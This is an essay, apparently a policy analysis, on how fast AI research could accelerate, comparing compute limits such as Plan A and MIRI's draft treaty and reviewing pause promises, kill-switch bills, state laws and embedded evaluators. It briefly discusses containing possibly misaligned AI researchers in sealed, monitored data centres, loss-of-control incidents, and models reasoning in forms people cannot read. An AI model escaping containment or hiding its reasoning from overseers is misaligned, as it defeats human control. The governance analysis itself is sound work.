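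Companies have begun to publish some of this information. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has reported on its staff's productivity, AI's role in development, its ability to oversee AI agents, and the resources they use. OpenAI has reported similar measures, along with the speed of its experiments and how often people have to step in. Neither company has said at what level of any measure it would limit automation. The paper does not propose one either. Without such a threshold, a company could repeatedly report alarming numbers without changing what it does.

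In their paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues argue that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. They also acknowledge that nobody has a precise definition of when an explosion has begun. Choosing one will be difficult because the feedback is hard to measure. A METR note describes the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the loop. Measuring that effect requires efficiency data from before and after a company adopts a better model, and other things will have changed in between.

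### Steady compute growth and faster progress

The most suggestive pattern an outsider could see is capability speeding up while compute grows at a constant rate. Suppose the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. A developer's effective training compute, which had been growing tenfold a year, suddenly grows 30-fold. At least two explanations fit:

| Yearly growth | Before | If software sped up | If the company moved and bought chips |
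|---|---|---|---|
| World's AI compute | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Developer's training compute | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 7.5-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 4-fold | 12-fold | 4-fold |
| Effective training compute | 10-fold | 30-fold | 30-fold |

In the last column, the developer doubled the share of its chips used for training and increased its share of the world's chips by 50%. Together these changes tripled the growth of its training compute, but its algorithms improved no faster than before. Someone with only supply-chain data would probably conclude that software progress had tripled.

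An outsider could wait until a shift of chips to training could no longer explain the acceleration. If the developer began by using 20% of its chips for training, it could double that share only a little more than twice, so acceleration that lasted beyond two or three years would be strong evidence for software. But this wait is longer than the safety windows of seven and 21 months in the faster scenarios. The developer could find out in an afternoon whether hardware explains the acceleration by checking how many chips it used for training each year.

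Something like this has already happened. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown at a roughly steady rate since 2024, while the doubling time of METR's time horizons has fallen from seven months to about 3.6 months. On the simplest version of the test, this looks like faster software progress.

The usual measure of compute may understate the hardware's contribution. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute as usually measured grew 2.6-fold. The usual measure counts arithmetic operations, but running agents also depends on memory and on communication between chips, both of which have improved a lot in newer hardware. If agents do a growing share of AI research, the hardware capacity relevant to research grew faster than compute as usually measured.

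A shift of chips towards the leading developers seems a weaker explanation for the change, at least for OpenAI up to the end of 2025. The electrical capacity OpenAI used tripled in 2024 and grew 3.2-fold in 2025. This growth was faster than the worldwide rate but barely accelerated, although newer chips did more computation per watt. Changes within the company, such as putting more compute into reinforcement learning, could have mattered more, but these figures don't show them.

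METR's assessment of Anthropic, which drew on internal data, is still the strongest evidence that AI has sped up software progress. Based on that assessment, AI probably did so, at least at Anthropic. However, outsiders can't fully check the assessment, and faster growth in spending may explain much of the speedup.

Even if software caused all of the speedup, that would not show that an explosion had begun. AI could raise the pace of research once, and scarce experiments could then keep it from rising further. In an explosion, the pace would continue to rise. The difference should become clear over the next several doublings if compute growth stays steady. If progress kept accelerating, that would be strong evidence against a nearby hardware limit. If it levelled off, the cause could be a hardware limit or a lack of good ideas.

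Data-centre tracking could provide a quicker test. Epoch often knows more than a year ahead when a large site should open, so an observer could publish a prediction beforehand. A developer that suddenly gets far more chips should speed up within months compared with its rivals if chips limit research, and change little if they don't. Developers may time their most ambitious projects to coincide with new sites, which would make chips look more important than they are. Unplanned delays would be better evidence. If a late grid connection left one company short of compute for six months and its software still improved as fast as its rivals', it would be hard to argue that chips were limiting its research. For either test, the developer would have to disclose which sites it uses and how much of their compute goes to research.

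## How an agreed limit on compute differs from a physical one

Compute could grow slowly because factories can't make chips any faster, or because governments agree to limit it. Either would slow AI, but the two limits differ in who controls them, whether they bind everyone, how they end, and whether algorithms keep improving in the meantime.

No single body controls a physical limit. TSMC, ASML and the memory makers each decide how much to build, mostly on commercial grounds, and the resulting shortage affects safety researchers as much as anyone else. Governments that agree on a limit can choose what it covers. For example, they could stop large training runs but let people keep using existing models. They could also choose badly, or design the limit to favour their own companies.

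If the world's factories make 10 million AI chips in a year, even a secret project can't get 20 million. An agreed limit, by contrast, binds only those who sign it and comply. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were weaker still because each bound only the company that paused.

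A shortage ends gradually as new factories open, and outsiders can usually see this coming years ahead, whereas a government can leave an agreement in a day.

Algorithms can improve under either limit, though more slowly if researchers lack chips for experiments. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, after five years a fixed cap on training runs would allow models that would take 243 times the cap to train today. Governments that agree to limit chips can also restrict research to try to prevent this, whereas a shortage directly limits only the chips.

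### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal for an agreed limit is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story of what Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues recommend that governments do, rather than a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and China delay it to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's view is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

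Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate the existing ones. They would then move nearly all chips into licensed data centres that both sides could inspect. Monitoring equipment, which Alexander expects to take one or two years to develop, would show each side what the other's chips are doing.

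Under this system, companies continue to train new models up to a ceiling on capabilities, which both governments raise at the same time. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo described the aim as research at a more regular pace, with progress every year. In the mid-2030s, the governments hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts. Millions or even billions of AI systems then spend several years on alignment research inside sealed data centres, where other AI systems and people watch them.

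Alexander gives three main reasons for not going even slower. Treaties decay, and he points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so dangerous AI might eventually need only the hardware of a university laboratory. Someone may also have hidden chips.

According to Alexander, the plan estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the others. The plan's supplement on secret projects, which a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The 1.5% that Alexander leaves untraced is therefore near the top of the range, and the most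 likely amount is smaller.

A hidden project would still have a lot of compute. The supplement's median estimate is 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. OpenAI had close to that much at the end of 2025, so a hidden project could probably train and run models like the leading ones of that time. The danger depends on how far it could advance beyond them.

According to a reply posted under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, apparently by the team behind the plan, a secret project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal, and a roughly 10% chance of outperforming top human experts by 2040 without anyone noticing. Alexander says such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. As a rule of thumb, the same team estimates that ten times as much compute makes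 an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the rule also holds in reverse, 30 times less compute would make progress about 11 times slower, so a year of work at a leading company's pace would take about 11 years.

Recent smuggling suggests that 98.5% is ambitious. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, is about 4% of the AI compute then running worldwide. Smugglers had to evade only export controls, whereas Plan A would give each side inspectors in the other's country. The smuggled chips would also be a tiny share of the world's total by 2030. But Epoch's wide range shows how uncertain outsiders are about chips that someone wants to hide, so governments would have trouble confirming that they had found 98.5% and not 96%.

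### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is a stock of hardware or algorithms that builds up unused during a slowdown and allows a sudden jump when the slowdown ends. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for three years while the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. When the ban ends, the stock is about 16 times as large, and a developer can immediately start a training run about 16 times the size of its last one. Without the ban, the developer would have reached that size in steps, and researchers could have studied the systems in between. The ban would have given researchers three more years before the takeoff but shortened the takeoff itself, when there is more to learn.

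In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that Plan A would create an enormous overhang, because it restricts software from about 2030 but lets compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the group's own rule of thumb, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Unused algorithms would also accumulate, because companies would publish discoveries that governments then forbade them to use. Anyone who broke the deal could use all of them at once, and by then many more companies and countries would have enough compute to try.

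A reader replied under a copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that compute is not the only input, and some steps take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment must run for a week, more chips will not shorten it. This is a good objection to the most extreme figure. If a year-long explosion consisted of four generations of models, making it 600 times as fast would leave less than four hours for each, too little time to test how an agent behaves over two days. The objection is much weaker against the 2033 figure, which leaves three or four days per generation. Even if fixed delays stretched that explosion from two weeks to two months, it would still be very dangerous.

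How much an overhang matters also depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson grants that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly have killed everyone anyway, making it faster does little extra harm. The overhang does the most harm if scarce compute would have prevented an explosion altogether. Plan A's building programme would then end that scarcity, and a collapse of the deal would cause an explosion that otherwise wouldn't have happened. Stronger evidence that takeoff is hardware-constrained therefore weakens the case for letting compute grow a hundredfold under a treaty.

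The plan relies on deterrence to prevent a collapse. Most American data centres would be in Mongolia and most Chinese ones in Canada, within reach of the other side's weapons. Chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the rival government. If one side cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centres. Davidson doubts that anyone could detect cheating and respond within days, and he doubts even more that they would choose to. China would know that if it destroyed American data centres, it would lose its own in return, along with chip factories and robots on both sides. The fear of retaliation that prevents a first strike in a nuclear stand-off would here prevent the punishment that the deal depends on. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a single false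 alarm could destroy much of the world economy.

Davidson's main alternative is to freeze hardware. Governments would ban new chip factories and data centres, and capabilities would rise slowly through better software. But software leaks to secret projects much more easily than chips do. Making models bigger is also probably a safer way to improve their capabilities, because a big model can do well while reasoning in text that people can read, whereas a small one may need a more efficient internal form that people can't. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would start with the freeze because it is easier to reverse. Governments can add chips later if software proves dangerous, but they would struggle to destroy factories worth trillions. The plan lists a version that limits compute among its ideas for further work.

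Plan A's two main risks both depend on how much faster research goes with more compute, which is uncertain. The table applies three possible values of this speedup to a hidden project with a thirtieth of a leading company's compute, and to a collapse of the deal after compute has grown 100-fold or 10,000-fold.

| Speed-up from 10 times the compute | Time a hidden project needs for a year's work | Faster explosion if the deal fails in 2033 | Faster explosion if it fails in 2040 |
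|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 years | 4 times | 16 times |
| 3 times | 5 years | 9 times | 81 times |
| 5 times (the group's estimate) | 11 years | 25 times | 625 times |

A collapse of the agreement would be catastrophic if AI progress depends heavily on compute, though hidden projects would then be slow. If compute matters little, hidden projects could succeed within a few years, but a collapse would be less dangerous. One reply included estimates of a 10% chance that secret projects succeed and about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or seriously degrades by 2040. Based on those estimates, a collapse deserves more attention than cheating.

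The end of a physical shortage causes a much smaller jump in compute than the end of an agreed limit. During a shortage, companies put every chip they can get to work within months, so there is no large stock of idle hardware. When the shortage eases, compute grows only as fast as factories and power plants open. Some hardware can still sit idle because of a single bottleneck, such as a late grid connection. But chips lose value quickly as newer ones appear, so companies have good reason to keep such stocks small.

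During a shortage, researchers can still accumulate knowledge, such as methods that need larger machines and plans for experiments they lack the chips to run. A company that opened one very large site could then progress suddenly, but other companies would usually have to wait for their own sites.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a much stricter agreement than Plan A. Their draft would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which might take decades. The US and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country.

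The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller ones. These limits are low by today's standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with that much compute.

Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100 equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a year to complete 10^24 operations, so this limit is consistent with the ban on training runs larger than that.

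The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade monitoring, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues call the ban regrettable but necessary. If algorithms kept getting three times as efficient every year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Inspectors could interview them, and whistleblowers could report violations.

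| | Plan A | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Superintelligence in about 2040 | No superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades |
| New models | Permitted up to a rising ceiling on capabilities | Banned above 10^24 training operations |
| Compute | Grows about 100-fold by 2033 | Existing and new chips stay under monitoring |
| Research on algorithms | Nearly all of it public, with limits on what companies may use | Banned if it advances general AI |
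| AI doing alignment research | The main use of the extra time | Too risky to rely on |
| Main worry about timing | A long deal will collapse | A pause of five years may be too short |

The plans differ most on research. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, recommends making almost all algorithms, code and experiments public immediately, while keeping the trained models secret. It roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would then leak to secret projects, compared with 14% if researchers had to live and work in sealed data centres. It accepts the leaks on the grounds that bad regulation is a bigger danger than secret projects. Companies would also have less reason to race for new algorithms if their competitors saw them immediately. Scher and colleagues would see a published breakthrough as permanently weakening the agreement, because nobody can take it back.

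They also disagree about letting AI do alignment research. Scher and colleagues argue that early human-level systems may be unable to solve alignment, or may be too misaligned to help. Alexander answers that the systems don't need to be trustworthy at first, because they can't escape a sealed, heavily guarded data centre. But containing a system doesn't show that its research is correct. Anthropic's experiments in 2026 found large gains mostly on problems with a numerical score, so Plan A depends on progress well beyond what anyone has demonstrated.

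The two plans could also follow one another. Plan A's story includes a shutdown of about six months in 2029, and Plan A describes a ban on large-scale AI research, similar to MIRI's, as one of four options. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their full agreement in stages. But they argue that governments must act before anyone trains AI that can do much of AI research, because after that governments would also have to control the use of existing models, which is more intrusive. That deadline may already be passing, since AI already does a growing share of AI research at Anthropic.

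### When people must judge the evidence

Monitoring can show that a company ran a certain program on a certain number of chips, but people still have to judge whether the result is too dangerous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A contains no procedure for settling disputes over that judgment. In an example it takes from the plan, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while people use them. The method would be worth a lot of money, but it would undermine the usual safety tests, because testers examine a model before release and these models could pick up new abilities afterwards. China might want to permit the method and the US to forbid it, or the reverse.

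The plan's answer is that publishing research lets academics, rival companies and courts examine the evidence, so regulators don't have to depend on experts from the company they regulate. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee similarly argues that outside audits can achieve a lot, but that anything short of full openness makes it harder to know whether people can trust these systems. Openness would probably improve the arguments on both sides, but it doesn't determine who wins when two governments have heard the same arguments and still disagree.

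The draft agreement leaves less to judgement, because inspectors can count operations more easily than they can measure danger. But its ban on research still requires judgement, because someone has to decide whether a paper on, say, better memory for medical software also advances general AI.

The commentator Séb Krier makes a related complaint, that Plan A settles too much beforehand and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the opposite is true. This is a fair reply, since the plan gives researchers years to study systems at one level before moving to the next. But the rules would be harder to correct, because each important change would need the consent of both governments.

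### Methods that need far less compute

A discovery that made dangerous AI possible on a few chips would defeat any limit on compute, whether agreed or physical. This risk is Scher and colleagues' main reason for restricting research. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training about sevenfold, equal to two years of ordinary progress, and they worry that the next such advance will come without warning. An approach outside today's neural networks might need even less compute.

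Plan A treats a breakthrough of this kind as unlikely. In the discussion under Mowshowitz's survey, one commenter argues that researchers have long been free to look for brain-like designs and haven't succeeded, so the task is probably hard. That record is reasonable evidence about human researchers, but weaker evidence about what millions of expert-level AI systems might find in the 2030s. The plan would restrict what those systems work on, and the restriction would have to hold for years.

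New hardware could also weaken the limit. One reader of the AI Futures Project blog claims that analog devices could eventually be at least a million times as efficient as today's chips. That is speculative, but a much smaller gain would make a count of H100s meaningless. Ordinary devices would weaken the limit more slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports the plan's estimate that training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year and a secret project could use them, that share would drop below 0.4% in three years. The plan suggests redesigning consumer chips so that they can't train AI, or capping the number produced.

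### Costs and abuse of power

Many critics have called Plan A a surveillance state. Alexander replies that its chip rules resemble US rules for addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop. He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, and notes that in January 2026 the Trump administration already required chipmakers to check their customers' identities.

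The comparison with medicines regulation works well for registration and inspection. It works less well for a switch that lets a foreign government turn off a country's data centres, because medicines regulation has no equivalent. The draft agreement would also go beyond medicines regulation by having governments watch thousands of individual researchers.

Alexander admits that Plan A would definitely reduce freedom in one way, by barring companies from releasing new open models from 2030. The plan tries to compensate by publishing algorithms and sharing compute among countries, so that dozens of companies could build comparable systems. He worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban without these measures. This seems the most realistic danger, because a government can ban open models on its own but needs other countries and reluctant companies to cooperate on the measures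 that spread power.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse central control of chips, but argue that having no agreement would be worse. A private company would then probably build superintelligence, they say, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This argument is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. Mowshowitz, who takes Plan A seriously without endorsing it, says that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence that soon should oppose the plan.

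### Whether scarcity helps governments agree

A concentrated supply chain makes an agreement easier to enforce, because inspectors at a few factories could track every new chip. Scher and colleagues warn that this advantage will shrink as hardware spreads and governments start building secret facilities, so delaying an agreement makes it harder to verify.

Scarcity makes it easier to agree on a limit to growth in compute, but harder to persuade anyone to hand over chips they already own. If factories can increase the world's compute by only 50% next year, nobody gives anything up by signing a treaty that caps growth at 50%. If they could increase it by 150%, the same cap would leave the world with 40% less compute at the end of the year than it could have had. Handing over existing chips is harder during a shortage because replacements could take years to arrive. Plan A requires this kind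 of concession when it moves data centres to places where a rival can destroy them.

The two main parties also start out unequal, since the US has several times as much AI compute as China. Davidson says Plan A would leave the US with 35% of the world's compute in 2040, China with 20% and other countries with 45%. Alexander thinks China would welcome such a deal because it is losing the race. Mowshowitz cites some critics who doubt that any deal would be acceptable to both, because China would refuse a permanent second place and the US would refuse equality. Davidson adds that if the deal failed, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race that followed. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog points out that China might gain even from a failed attempt to cheat, since the deal would have slowed the US in the meantime.

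A freeze on hardware would ruin the growth plans of suppliers such as TSMC, ASML and the memory makers, and the governments of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would have reason to resist it. Plan A would give the same companies a hundredfold expansion to supply. They might therefore accept Plan A more readily than a freeze, even though Plan A would create a larger overhang that a freeze would avoid.

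## Responses that institutions can prepare in advance

A company, a US state or a national government can prepare for a takeoff alone, and most such preparations are far easier to arrange than a treaty limiting compute, which needs the consent of at least two rival governments. But Chan and colleagues point out that an intelligence explosion would move too fast for ordinary policymaking, so officials would have to prepare their responses beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in.

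A prepared response has four parts. The first is a trigger, a condition agreed beforehand that sets off the response when someone observes it. The second is a person or body with the authority to act. The third is the capacity to carry out the decision, such as a way to stop particular programs in a data centre. The fourth is rehearsal, because an untested plan can fail over a small problem, such as the only engineer with the password being on a plane.

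Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, writes that the United States has no defined risk thresholds and no response between doing nothing and a shutdown that would affect the whole world. He argues that procedures should be in place before an emergency.

### A company's promise to pause

Anthropic promised to pause training if it couldn't control a model, but weakened that promise in February 2026. The promise is a useful test of these four parts.

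The trigger depended on the company's own judgement. Even with the more specific threshold in its safety policy, AI that roughly doubles the pace of progress, the company reached two apparently conflicting conclusions within two days in November. People will argue over a trigger like that just when they need to act on it.

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 showed that capacity was less of a problem. OpenAI also got some practice, which may be one reason it resumed training much sooner after its September incident than after its July one.

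The main weakness was that the managers who would have ordered a pause could also rewrite the promise to pause. They had most reason to do so when a rival was close behind and a pause would be most damaging.

A law can move part of that authority outside the company. New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish any material change, and their reasons for it, within 30 days, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Anthropic could still have weakened its promise under this law, and would have risked a penalty only if it had kept the promise in writing and then broken it. The penalty is also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the act's minimum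 for a large developer, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours.

### An order to shut down

In July 2026, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a federal law that has a clearer trigger and gives the decision to an authority outside the company. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss-of-control event, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The secretary would consult the Director of National Intelligence and the Commerce Department, and would restrict a model before shutting it down.

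The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) would also give the department 90 days from enactment to issue a rule on shutdowns. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, or suspend particular accounts and patterns of use.

Loss of control is a better trigger for prepared responses to a takeoff than deaths or damage, because it can happen earlier and do little harm. Deaths and damage are poor triggers because AI can speed up AI research tenfold without hurting anyone, and by the time a much more capable system had killed 10 people, it could be too late to learn from weaker ones. The break-in at Hugging Face in July would have been an obvious candidate for a loss-of-control trigger.

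The government's choice of power also matters during a chip shortage, because an order meant to slow a dangerous developer could speed up its research instead. An order to stop a model from running could end its use in research too. But if the order only cut off the model's users, it would free the chips that had been serving them, and the developer could move those chips to research. With the compute shares in Gan's main scenario, moving all the customers' compute to capability research would speed up that research by about 38%.

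### What Chan and colleagues propose

Chan and colleagues published the most complete programme of preparation in September 2026. The co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who would have to live with these measures themselves. The programme would let governments see how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to steer or slow that automation, and prepare society for the results.

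To improve visibility, governments would require companies to report standard indicators to officials and outside auditors. The reports would include measures of automation and its effect on progress. They would also describe how companies decide to expand internal use of a new system, where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions, and what has gone wrong. Stricter rules would apply to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or pass a set level of it, which the paper does not specify.

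Chan and colleagues also suggest having independent evaluators test a system before the company uses it internally, or placing evaluators inside the company. They compare the second option to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of keeping resident inspectors at power plants. An evaluator inside the company could report events the day they happen, much sooner than a quarterly filing would. New York will require large developers to file quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so the earliest events in a summary may be four months old when it arrives. In the software-driven scenario, where effective compute grows a thousandfold in seven months, it would grow about 50-fold in those four months. It would grow almost fourfold in the partly limited scenario and by about half in the strongly limited one.

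Embedded evaluators mostly help with triggers. If they can only write reports, someone else has to decide what to do. They also depend on what the company lets them see and publish, as METR found when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it considered most informative.

For steering, the paper suggests making continued development conditional on, for example, reliable monitoring of automated research. Another possible condition is a limit on how fast capabilities may increase. If regulators limited growth in effective compute to tenfold a year, which is about the recent pace, the seven-month and 21-month windows would stretch to three years. The limit would have no effect in the strongly limited scenario, where effective compute grows only about threefold a year. Regulators could therefore adopt it without knowing which scenario they are in. Enforcing it would be much harder, because estimates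 of how fast algorithms have been improving range from threefold to tenfold a year, and a developer could spend months disputing whether it had broken the limit.

Data-centre operators could also agree with companies and governments on ways to pause specific AI research workloads without interrupting other customers. Such a pause works better when chips are scarce, because the developer can't easily move the work to idle machines elsewhere. It also costs the developer less, since the chips can serve paying customers in the meantime. But outside monitoring can't show which chips are doing research, so an operator would need either the developer's cooperation or monitoring equipment already installed.

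Other measures are meant to prevent accidents and wars. Developers would run certain evaluations and research systems on isolated networks. Governments would tell each other about incidents, say whether and how they would try to deter a rival from scaling up automated research, and practise with war games.

A war game can show how long a decision takes. Suppose a company needs three days to report a dangerous jump in research ability, an agency takes a week to assess it, and ministers argue for two more weeks before ordering a pause. In the software-driven scenario, effective compute would more than double in those 24 days. If practice cut the process to five days, the increase would be less than 20%.

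To help society adapt, governments would write emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI. They would also fund medical defences against AI-assisted biological attacks, set legal limits on their own use of AI, and give citizens' groups access to AI systems that could help detect abuses. Good plans for a loss of control may not exist yet. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists about 400 open questions, including what emergency plan would be suitable for companies and governments. The plan would need to cover both how to limit the immediate harm and how to learn the right lessons from it.

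The programme covers the capacity to respond in much more detail than the triggers for a response. It describes nearly every measure as something policymakers should consider, and it doesn't specify what level of any indicator should lead to a pause. A government could therefore adopt the whole programme and still not know when to act.

### Which measures would arrive in time

An ordinary law takes a long time to come into effect. New York's RAISE Act took about a year and a half after passage. The legislature passed it in June 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and the governor signed the final version in March 2026. The office in charge of the law hired its deputy director that September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).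 The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, and a registration portal is now open.

Most of Illinois's frontier AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, less than six months after the governor signed it on 7 July 2026. The law's annual independent audits, which neither New York nor California requires, begin in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California will require AI auditors to register from 2029, although Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that the governor has since ordered some deadlines moved forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing approved auditors inside AI companies.

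The table compares these dates with the three scenarios, assuming for illustration that the safety window opens on 1 January 2027. "In time" means only that a measure takes effect before the window closes.

| Measure | Software-driven (closes August 2027) | Partly limited (closes October 2028) | Strongly limited (closes end of 2032) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement powers, since August 2026 | In time | In time | In time |
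| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | In time for two quarterly summaries, the second just before the window closes | In time for six | In time for 23 |
| Illinois incident reports, from January 2027 | In time | In time | In time |
| US–China incident channel, announced September 2026 | Only if both sides quickly agree on what to report | Probably in time | In time |
| Illinois audits, from January 2028 | Five months late | In time for one at most | In time for five |
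| California auditor registration, from 2029 | Too late | In time only if the state moves it forward | In time |
| A new law as slow as the RAISE Act | Almost a year late | In time, with two to three months left | In time |

Incident reports are due much sooner than quarterly summaries. New York and Illinois require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. California allows 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. In the software-driven scenario, effective compute would grow by about 10% in 72 hours and 60% in 15 days.

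New York's 72-hour reporting deadline runs only from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical incident has happened. Anthropic searched its records about three months after its earliest incident of 2026, so the deadline would not have helped before then. A duty to search test records every week would probably have saved far more time than a shorter reporting deadline.

The state laws also have limited reach inside companies. Chan and colleagues find gaps in the reporting rules of the California and New York laws and the EU's code of practice. New York's quarterly summaries do cover internal use, but two companies could describe it in such different terms that nobody could compare their summaries.

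The European Commission has the broadest powers already in force. It can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one from the European market. Losing European customers would be expensive, but it wouldn't stop a company from using an unreleased model for research in the United States. As with Lieu's bill, it might even free some chips for that research.

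A channel between the US and China could carry a warning within hours, but the two governments must first agree on what counts as an incident, who reports it and how the other side can tell an honest warning from a trick. War games would be a good way to test the channel, since neither side could trust it if its first use came during a crisis.

Some of the state measures could also take effect later than planned. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If a judge suspended one of these laws for six months, that law would miss most of the seven-month window. At the federal level, leading AI companies have signed a voluntary accord on internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* notes that no comprehensive federal framework exists and that it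 is unclear what the incoming Democratic Congress will do. If Congress passed a law in June 2027 and it took as long as New York's to take effect, it would start at the very end of 2028, after the 21-month window closed.

### Chip factories and the speed of takeoff

If takeoff is fast, policies on where to build chip factories come too late to affect it. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020, and the factory took about five years to produce its first chips. A similar project would produce no chips within either the seven-month or the 21-month window.

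The further argument that chip production matters little even in a slow takeoff is weaker. It holds that the economic gains would go mainly to whoever uses AI best, and that companies can rent computing power from abroad. But when compute limits progress, a country with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many AI researchers and deny that capacity to others. Controls on chip sales also take effect sooner than new factories do. By one informal estimate, they begin to affect a rival's AI models after about two years, compared with about five for controls on chipmaking machines. Even controls on chip sales would therefore come slightly too late for a 21-month window.

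New chip factories also shorten the window. If they restored compute's old growth rate after five years, the last year of the six-year window in the strongly limited scenario would shrink to about six months. Governments may have good reasons to subsidise these factories, such as depending less on Taiwan, but if they do, they can't also count on the chip shortage to give safety researchers more time.

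Limits on data centres work somewhat faster. In July 2026, New York's governor suspended construction of large data centres in the state for a year. Developers can build elsewhere, so the suspension will probably have little effect on the total supply of compute. In Illinois, a new group of officials and experts will consider making incentives or operating approval for data centres depend on a company's safety standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois Governor JB Pritzker establishes AI cabinet amid calls for greater regulation*. A finished site waiting for approval is very valuable during a chip shortage, so such conditions could give the state real influence. But the group will be working on its proposals through 2027, and the shortest window would have closed by then.

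The table sorts the main measures by the speed of takeoff in which they are most worth having.

| Measure | Most useful in | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and standard indicators | Any takeoff | They are cheap, partly in place, and help show which limit is binding |
| Embedded evaluators | Any takeoff | They can raise an alarm in a day and keep working for years |
| Isolated networks for research systems | Any takeoff | Containment matters at every speed, and companies have already begun improving it |
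| Vaccine factories and stockpiles | A slow takeoff | Building them takes years, even if AI designs the vaccine quickly |
| New fabs and policies on where to build them | A slow takeoff | They take about five years to have an effect |
| New agencies and auditor registration | A slow takeoff | Laws, hiring and training take one to three years |
| Advance authority to pause research workloads | A fast takeoff | In a slow one, legislators have time to debate a pause |
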